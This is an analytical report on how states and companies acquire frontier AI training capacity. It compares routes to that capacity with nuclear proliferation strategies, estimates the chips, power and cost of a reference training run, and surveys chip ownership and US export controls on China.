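# How states and firms acquire the capacity to train frontier AI models

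## What frontier training capacity is, and the four routes to it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build them. Everyone else either uses what those companies offer or tries to build something comparable. Frontier training capacity is the combination of specialised chips, electricity, money, skilled people and the know-how to make them work together that an actor needs to train a model about as capable as the best one then in existence. Acquiring it is a matter of security policy as well as industry and finance, because governments restrict the sale of the chips, and some buyers therefore have reason to conceal what they own.

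### How developers make and run a model

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a frontier model may have a trillion or more. At the start of a training run, the weights are random. Software feeds the model text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. The software measures the error, works out which way to change each weight to reduce it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, and the result is a file of weights.

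Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For text models, a rule of thumb gives the total as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to correct the weights. A model that uses 1 trillion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

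A single chip would take far too long to do that much computation. An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Nvidia's H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real run, so one H100 would need about 9,500 years. Developers therefore use a cluster, which is thousands of accelerators, usually on one site, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on the same run. The network matters as much as the number of accelerators because each one handles a slice of the work and they have to pool their results at every step, so a slow link or a dead chip can hold up the rest. Ten thousand accelerators spread across a hundred unconnected offices would count the same in a national inventory as ten thousand in one cluster, but they could not train the same model at anything like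 the same speed.

Pretraining, the long first stage, produces a model that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers fix this in post-training by training the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, they also use problems that software can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Post-training began as a cheap final step but is now a substantial expense.

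Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. It takes about two FLOP per weight per token, because the weights are not updated. A single copy of a large model needs a modest number of accelerators, but a company with hundreds of millions of users needs many copies. The same accelerators can generally be used for both training and inference.

### Capacity, possession and access

Public debate often does not distinguish between being able to train a frontier model, possessing one, and having access to one over the internet.

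Access is the weakest. A hospital group that pays an American company to use its model gets answers but not the model's weights. The company can log requests, refuse them, change the model overnight or close the account, for its own reasons or because its government orders it to.

An actor possesses a model when it holds the weights and can run them on hardware it controls. It may have trained, licensed or stolen the model, or downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer lets anyone copy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Such a file is hard to take back once someone has it. But an actor that has a model's weights cannot necessarily train its successor, and the model will fall behind as others release better ones.

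Frontier training capacity is the ability to train the next frontier model. A company can have this capacity before it has a model, as when it has finished its cluster and hired its researchers but not yet trained anything. A firm that rents a cluster has training capacity for as long as the lease runs and the cluster owner's government permits it.

The distinction between capacity, possession and access matters for policy because the usual tools each act on a different one. Export controls on chips affect capacity, security at developers protects against unwanted possession of their models, and account bans and regional blocks limit access. A country that cannot buy enough accelerators to train a frontier model can still download a good open-weight one.

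The same distinction applies to nuclear weapons. Enrichment plants and weapons designers amount to capacity, a finished bomb is possession, and an ally under another state's nuclear guarantee has something like access, because it benefits for as long as the guarantor is willing.

### Narang's four strategies and their counterparts in AI

Most research on nuclear proliferation is about why states want the bomb. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Vipin Narang studied how they try to get it. He identified four strategies (sprinting, hedging, sheltered pursuit and hiding) and built a theory of which one a state will choose, given its threats, allies and domestic politics. He expanded the argument into a book, *Seeking the Bomb* (2022).

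No published work appears to apply these strategies fully to acquiring AI capacity. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) comes closest, but it uses hedging, hiding and sprinting to discuss how AI might help a state build a nuclear weapon undetected. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on what steadied the superpower rivalry in the Cold War. It proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is less likely to end in conflict. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how competition over AGI, above all between the United States and China, may affect international security. The AI versions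 of the four strategies below are therefore this report's adaptation of Narang's, not an established scheme.

Sprinting is the most straightforward route. Its aim is to "weaponize as quickly as possible", in the article's words as quoted by Shellenberger in *How Nations Go Nuclear*. A review from NDU Press (2024) describes it as an open dash, limited only by the state's economy and science, and adds that Narang thinks only major powers can attempt it. The Soviet Union sprinted after 1945 and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Its scientists worked in closed cities, but the programme was open in the sense that it did not depend on secrecy to survive, because no one was in a position to stop it.

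In AI the counterpart is rapid independent development, in which an actor builds frontier training capacity as fast as it can, under its own control, and without needing others to overlook what it is doing. Google fits this description about as closely as any actor does. It designs its own accelerators and has a large advertising business to pay for data centres, but it relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the chips, so independence is a matter of degree.

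A hedger develops the option of building a nuclear weapon but puts off deciding whether to build one. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* describes Narang's three types of hedger. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and Germany, worry that the United States might abandon them. Hard hedgers, such as Sweden and Switzerland, were less close to the United States and still decided against acquiring weapons. Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, have some of the technology but have not turned it into a weapons programme. Japan is the clearest example of a hedger. The Arms Control Association's review of Narang's book, *Seeking the Bomb*, describes how Japan let it be known that it would go nuclear unless the United States gave it an unequivocal guarantee, and how it treated its civilian nuclear energy programme as a "latent deterrent".

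The AI equivalent of nuclear hedging is holding capacity in reserve. A state might keep a mid-sized national cluster, researchers who have trained smaller models, and a site with a large grid connection, while its ministries and companies go on buying access from abroad. This shortens its breakout time, the time from a decision to train a frontier model to having one. Insurance hedging carries over best, because depending on a foreign provider's model raises much the same worry as depending on a foreign security guarantee. But plenty of countries have data centres and computer scientists without planning a frontier programme. Unless hedging also requires some sign of intent, such as a budget line, a contingency plan or a right to requisition private chips, the term would cover every industrial economy.

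In sheltered pursuit, a state builds its weapon while a stronger state protects it from the consequences. Pakistan did this in the 1980s. The United States needed Pakistani territory to supply the Afghan resistance to the Soviet occupation, and for most of the decade it withheld the sanctions its own laws provided for. It cut off aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

A patron-supported AI programme depends on chips, money or protection from a stronger state or firm, but it matches Narang's category less closely than the names suggest. Washington mostly gave Pakistan immunity and did not supply centrifuges, while an AI patron mostly supplies accelerators, cloud capacity, capital or an export licence. This makes the client more dependent, because a programme that loses its protector may still be able to use the plant it has built, but one that loses its supplier of accelerators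 will soon be working with old ones. Nuclear cases in which the patron was a supplier are a better comparison, such as France helping Israel build its reactor at Dimona.

A state that hides tries to finish its nuclear arsenal before other states discover it. Allison and Herzog describe the means as secrecy, covert procurement and deception. Iraq is the standard example. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War. According to NDU Press, hiding invites violent reprisals and crippling sanctions, so states with better choices avoid it.

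Covert development in AI means building or using capacity while concealing it from those who might stop it. An actor can hide the cluster itself, the origin of its chips, or the purpose of a run on a known cluster. The last has no close nuclear parallel. Ordinary commercial secrecy does not count, because every developer guards its methods from competitors and including it would make the whole industry covert.

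Actors can change routes. Allison and Herzog point out that a hedger may go into hiding if detection weakens, and that a hider who fears exposure may start to sprint. They express this pressure as an index, the proliferator's ability to evade detection minus the ability of others to detect it. Their present value of −30 (20 minus 50) illustrates the detectors' lead and is not a measurement. The numbers matter little for AI, but there too an actor's choice between waiting and concealing depends on how well others can detect what it is doing.

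Starting from a model someone else has trained is a common way of getting ahead, but it makes more sense to treat it as a shortcut that an actor on any of the four routes may take than as a fifth route. The nearest nuclear parallel is the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's customers still had to build and run the plants, whereas someone who downloads model weights skips most of the equivalent labour, at least up to the level of that model.

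### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest at the bottleneck, which in both cases is physical and hard to hide. Allison and Herzog explain that uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large, observable plants. A team can do the final assembly of a weapon in a small laboratory, so monitoring has concentrated on the fissile material. A frontier AI cluster likewise needs substations, cooling equipment and very large chip orders, whereas the research that makes a training run succeed can take place in an ordinary office. Outsiders who want to slow an AI programme therefore target the chips.

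Narang's framework fits AI imperfectly, first because he studied states, while private companies hold much of the capacity in AI and make many of the decisions. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A firm answers to investors and customers, and it can rent capacity in another country, merge with a rival, go bankrupt or act as patron to another firm. Narang explains a state's choice of strategy largely by its security, and there is no reason to expect that explanation to predict what a company will do, though his descriptions of the strategies themselves apply better to companies.

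Civilian and military uses of AI hardware are also much harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. Inspectors can sample uranium and measure its enrichment. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% of the fissile isotope uranium-235, while weapons designers want around 90%. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept such inspections at their civilian facilities. A cluster used to run a customer chatbot one week can be used to train a model for an intelligence agency the next, with no change in the hardware that an inspector could see, and no comparable treaty obliges its owner to admit inspectors. An AI hedger can therefore build capacity by running a profitable cloud business, without the legal cover that a nuclear hedger needs from a power programme.

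Frontier training capacity is relative to the best model in existence, so an actor that reaches the frontier can lose its place by standing still. GPT-4 was among the most capable models anywhere when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but a developer that could only match it today would be well behind. Similarly, a reserve that nobody renews gives a longer breakout time every year. Nuclear capacity is more lasting, since a bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city and a state that has acquired nuclear weapons remains a nuclear power until it gives them up. It is also easier to confirm, because a nuclear test shows that a state has a working bomb, while the evidence that a developer has reached the frontier is scores on benchmarks whose relevance people dispute.

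How much this last difference matters depends on what an actor wants. An actor that wants to compete with the leaders has to keep paying, but one that wants a particular ability, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, may need only a roughly fixed level of capability, which better chips and methods make cheaper to reach. For the second kind of actor, the nuclear model of a threshold crossed once is more accurate.

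## What a frontier training run requires in chips, power and money

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or for other chips. A developer that wants a larger run needs more chips, faster chips, higher utilisation or more time.

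### The reference run

The reference run is a hypothetical training run of 5×10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. At 40% utilisation, the chip does about 3.4×10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so the run needs about 146,000 H100s, or 350 million chip-hours.

Most public figures on what such a run needs come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that works from satellite images, permits, company disclosures and chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a figure of 1,453 watts for each installed H100, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. At that rate, the reference cluster would draw about 212 MW before cooling and power conversion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1.3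 as the typical ratio of total facility power to IT power, so the cluster would need about 275 MW at the grid connection.

For a single run, renting is far cheaper than building. Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, so the reference run would cost between $525 million and $1.05 billion, or $700 million at $2. Building the cluster would cost about $8 billion, based on Epoch AI's typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is IT hardware. The owner can, however, reuse the cluster. Electricity is a small part of the cost. With the energy factors Epoch AI applied to xAI's Grok 4, the run would use about 450 GWh, which costs $36 million to $90 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

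Google has a site of about this size in Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates its capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents, its IT power at 237 MW and its cost at $9.0 billion. The number of H100-equivalents is found by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and adding up the results. At 40% utilisation, Omaha could do the reference run in about 73 days. The match in power and cost is reassuring, but it would be more so if a second institute had made the estimate. The match also depends on the third building, which Epoch AI assumes began operating at the end of June 2026 because it looked nearly complete in May. The first two buildings alone hold 88,000 H100-equivalents and would need about 166 days.

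That third building adds more computing power than the first two combined, using half as much electricity, which shows how much electricity requirements depend on the generation of chip. Nvidia's GB200 draws 2,090 watts but is equivalent to 2.53 H100s. About 58,000 GB200s would need about 120 MW to do the reference run.

The other assumptions affect the chip count as much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports utilisation between 17% and 55% in its database of models. The reference run would need 344,000 H100s at the lowest rate and 106,000 at the highest. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed, could use 73,000 if utilisation did not fall. A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer that started later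 with better chips and methods would overtake them. A nine-month run would need about 53,000 H100s.

### Why 5×10^26 FLOP

The reference point here is Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 5×10^26 FLOP, the largest estimate for any model when the RAND Forecasting Initiative question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened that September. A year later, Epoch's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although other parts of the summary, such as the largest data centre, were out of date. No public estimate appears to exist for the closed models of 2026.

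Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million, are uncertain because they rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch calls often vague. If training took 5×10^26 FLOP, those hours imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak 16-bit throughput, slightly above any utilisation in Epoch's database. Either xAI did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, or the estimate of FLOP or hours is inaccurate.

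So 5×10^26 is the largest run with a public estimate, but it may not be the frontier of late 2026. If training compute has kept growing at its long-run rate of fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs are now seven or eight times bigger. That is far from certain, because flagship models do not all follow the trend. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

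### What the final run leaves out

The 350 million chip-hours cover one successful run. Before that run, a developer experiments at smaller scales, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. This is partly a precaution. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says that developers want to know they have the algorithm right before they commit to a long and costly run.

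Denain and Wu estimated how much of this spending goes into the runs that produce released models. For OpenAI in 2024, they put it at 9.6% of about $5 billion in research and development (R&D) compute. Two much smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai had spent $216 million (12.3% on final runs) and MiniMax had spent $141 million (22.6%). At those shares, the developer of a $700 million run would need roughly $3 billion to $7 billion of R&D compute.

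A latecomer might be able to spend less, since it can copy what worked for the leaders and skip the dead ends. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also depends on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it. Denain and Wu regard the evidence, which covers only three companies, as inconclusive. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the spending data come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter's spending was a projection. The largest run included in the figure, GPT-4.5, might have used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

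Two runs with the same FLOP count can also need clusters of very different sizes, depending on how much of the computation is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. The model has to write out its attempts, during which the chips mostly wait on memory. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and the calculation in their appendix uses a still lower figure. If a fifth of the reference run's FLOP were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, that fifth would take as many chip-hours as the other four-fifths, and the whole run would need 234,000 H100s instead of 146,000.

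Compute is only part of an R&D budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025, about $8 billion of it on compute. The remaining $11 billion had to cover everything else, including staff and data.

### Research, training and inference

Developers also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing power five American developers use for all purposes, whether they own or rent the chips. The last column compares each total with the 146,000 H100s of the reference run.

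| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Multiple of the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 11 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 |

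The intervals are wide because developers seldom disclose how many chips they have. OpenAI has published its power capacity, and Epoch AI uses that figure and Nvidia's sales mix to estimate how many chips it has. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI also has to guess how much of the parent company's chip fleet goes to the AI laboratory rather than to advertising, search and cloud customers.

OpenAI is the best-documented case of how developers divide compute between R&D and inference. In 2024 it spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. By 2025 the split was about even, with some 900,000 H100-equivalents for each use at the end of the year. At Anthropic, most compute spending in 2025 still went to research and training. Google DeepMind may have used around a million H100-equivalents for R&D, but Epoch AI infers this from an accounting line that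 also includes philanthropy and legal costs, and calls the evidence weak. Separating research from training is even harder. OpenAI's accounts list them as different items, but outsiders do not know how it distinguishes them.

These proportions shrink the apparent surplus. If OpenAI still gave a tenth of its R&D compute to final runs, as in 2024, it would have had an average of about 90,000 H100-equivalents working on them at the end of 2025. That is enough for only two reference runs a year, even though its fleet was twelve times the size of the reference cluster. A government programme with no customers could use a much larger share of its chips for training, but it would have no inference revenue to pay for them.

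### Two thresholds that move apart

The number of chips a state or firm will need two years from now depends on whether it wants to reach a fixed level of capability or to be at the frontier.

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, matching the reference run's model two years later takes a ninth of the compute, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, at a rent of around $80 million. Chip performance per dollar has also risen 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If rents fell at the same pace, the bill would drop to about $35 million.

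The tripling is uncertain, and compounding over two years magnifies the uncertainty. *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki page that summarises research by Epoch, reports that the required compute halves every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The central value is close to a tripling of efficiency each year, which reduces the requirement to about 18,000 H100-equivalents after two years. At the fast end of the interval, efficiency grows 5.3-fold a year and the requirement falls to about 5,000. At the slow end, it grows 1.8-fold a year and the requirement is still about 45,000. On the cost figures above, the 5,000-chip cluster would cost about $300 million to build, which many more governments and companies could afford than the $2.5 billion for the 45,000-chip cluster.

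Prices for using models have fallen even faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for a given level of performance, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. These declines don't measure training efficiency, since cheaper chips, smaller models and thinner profit margins all lower the price of inference. But the wide range is a reason not to expect one rate of progress for every capability. A state or firm gets the gains in training efficiency only if it learns the methods behind them, and the leading developers do not publish all of theirs.

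Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, the number of chips needed would rise from 146,000 H100-equivalents to about 3.6 million in two years, if the length of the run and utilisation stay the same. The 90% interval gives a range of 2.3 million to 5.3 million. Using a different method, Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million.

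No known site is big enough yet. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because chips have improved. But two more years at that rate would raise the cost of the final run from $700 million to more than $8 billion, and the cost of the cluster from $8 billion to about $100 billion. Epoch AI forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater project will cost more than $100 billion by completion.

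After two years, an actor that keeps up with the frontier needs more than 200 times as many chips as one that aims only for the level of capability it started with. So a claim that a country "can" or "cannot" train advanced AI is of little use without a date and a level of capability. By Epoch AI's count, the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and extrapolating the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

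### One run on several sites

Frontier training runs have been growing faster than the sites that house them. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity of a single site doubles every 7 months, and the record power capacity every 10 months. The largest sites still have enough capacity for now, as Colossus 2 could finish the reference run in about ten days at 40% utilisation. But in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) expects that a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can generate. A developer could get around that limit by connecting several sites.

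The usual way to split training across sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch, which is the text used for one update of the model's weights. Each site then calculates how it would change the weights. The sites exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, average them and all make the same update. They do not have to exchange training text during the run, but they have to exchange gradients after every batch, and the gradients take up as much space as the model itself.

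Epoch AI worked through an extreme case in which 10 GW is divided among 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. The hypothetical run uses 5×10^28 FLOP over 100 days, a hundred times the compute of the reference run, to train a model with 72 trillion weights. It needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves a little under 5 seconds for each batch. To keep the delay within 5% of that time, the sites have to finish each exchange of data within a quarter of a second. Light can travel the ring in only 24 milliseconds, but the volume of data is a harder problem. It requires links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

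Such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding chips. The run would take at most five days longer, or less if the sites began sending gradients while still calculating. Real networks may cost more. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres, although those links presumably carry more than training traffic. A run on many sites also has more points of failure and needs permits in more places. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power.

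Developers already train models across more than one site, though over shorter distances. SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Google divided the Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings. Epoch AI guesses that the run used two to four buildings and between 5×10^25 and 5×10^26 FLOP. The top of that range would equal the reference run. Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart, with a model of 340 billion weights. Companies disclose too little for anyone to tell which multi-site run has been the largest.

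All of this relies on dedicated fibre. The same method is unworkable over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years to train at a typical home upload speed. Researchers get around this by letting each participant work through up to 500 batches before exchanging anything, and by compressing what it sends, but this makes training less efficient. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the compute by a third, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times the FLOP for the same result. The largest internet runs up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Their compute has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI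 doubts that volunteers and small firms will assemble enough chips to catch up this decade.

An actor whose chips are scattered may need dedicated links between sites to attempt a frontier run at all. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) puts Europe's operating capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, in clusters that are each too small for frontier work. Pooled without loss, those chips would finish the reference run in just under 120 days, provided that nobody in Europe used them for anything else. The count is probably low, because the paper's figure for the whole United States, 1.4 million, is smaller than Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone. But even if the count missed several times as many European chips as it included, Europe would still fall short of the 3.6 million that the frontier may require two years later, and connecting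 sites does not add chips.

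## Who holds the chips, and how China obtains them under export controls

A handful of companies do nearly all the work in the chip supply chain, and at one stage a single company does. This concentration makes export controls possible, and it means that even a rich state or firm may find nobody willing to sell it what it wants.

### From the lithography machine to the server

Chipmakers print circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. The Dutch government has never licensed the sale of one to China. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, therefore uses older ASML machines and prints each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

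TSMC uses ASML's machines to make the processors that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. It also packages many of them, which means mounting each processor beside stacks of memory on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly. A shortage of packaging capacity limited Nvidia's output for much of 2023 and 2024.

Three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in those stacks: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, which the processor can read at 4.8 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Slow memory makes even a fast processor perform poorly on AI work, especially inference.

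Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. It sells the chips to computer makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. A chip may change hands several times before it is used.

Much of this chain lies outside the United States, which regulates it through its foreign direct product rules. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that these rules apply to goods made abroad, even goods with no American parts, if they were made with American technology, software or essential equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment.

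### Who owns the chips, and who gets the next ones

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated chip sales among owners, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and the size of known data centres. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five.

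A later Epoch AI estimate, from October 2026, uses import data to track chips by country instead of by owner. By this estimate, 72% of the supply since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share is higher than the earlier 5% partly because that figure leaves out smuggled chips, which add about 3% of the world total by Epoch AI's median estimate. The two estimates also cover different periods and use different methods.

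OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they train on. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. A newcomer can rent chips too, but cloud providers already have very large orders from existing customers.

New chips are allocated well in advance rather than sold to the highest bidder on the day. Chip designers reserve production at TSMC and the memory makers based on orders from their biggest customers. Hyperscalers come first because they can order in huge volumes and pay early. Nvidia's backlog gives some idea of the queue. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new export rules in November 2026 could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops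 Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting. She was speaking to investors and had reason to reassure them, but a company with a weak order book could hardly have made the claim.

Smaller buyers can rent chips from a cloud company, wait, or have their government negotiate for them, as Gulf governments have done. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do little to help them, because most stay in their designers' data centres or go to a few large partners.

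Governments ration chips as well. Since January 2026, American rules have put American customers ahead of Chinese ones, and scarcity has produced a similar system inside China. According to a leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators to train a frontier model and was allotted 16,000. Huawei could make about 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies combined. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, as Tom's Hardware points out, but the numbers are plausible. If Liang meant Huawei's Ascend 910C, he wanted the equivalent of about 154,000 H100s, slightly more than the reference cluster of 146,000, and was allotted the equivalent of about 12,000.

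### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832.

The first broad controls, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both a TPP of 4,800 and a set speed for exchanging data with other chips. They also covered equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories and, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, barred Americans anywhere from supporting such factories without permission. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese customers bought roughly 237,000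 A800s and H800s in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its chip export controls in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS dropped the communication speed criterion, so a chip's performance alone was now enough to require a licence. It added a limit on performance density, which relates processing power to chip size, so that buyers could not simply combine many small chips. The controls also covered firms operating outside China if their headquarters or ultimate parent was in China.

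The 2023 revision extended licensing requirements to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not on the list and soon became large importers of AI chips.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to restricting China's ability to make its own chips. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report that BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The accompanying rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024), applied the foreign direct product principle to chipmaking equipment.

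A month later, the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate the global chip market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required a licence for advanced chips everywhere and also controlled the weights of advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies were in the top tier, China and other states under arms embargoes were in the bottom one, and everyone else had a quota. The ordinary quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, a third of the reference cluster. A middle-tier country would therefore have needed special authorisation to assemble a frontier cluster on its territory.

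The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but just before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 export limits, giving it fast memory but only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. The Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China in April but relented in July. In August the administration announced a deal under which the government would take 15% of the revenue from such sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). By then Beijing was discouraging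 Chinese companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25% cut.

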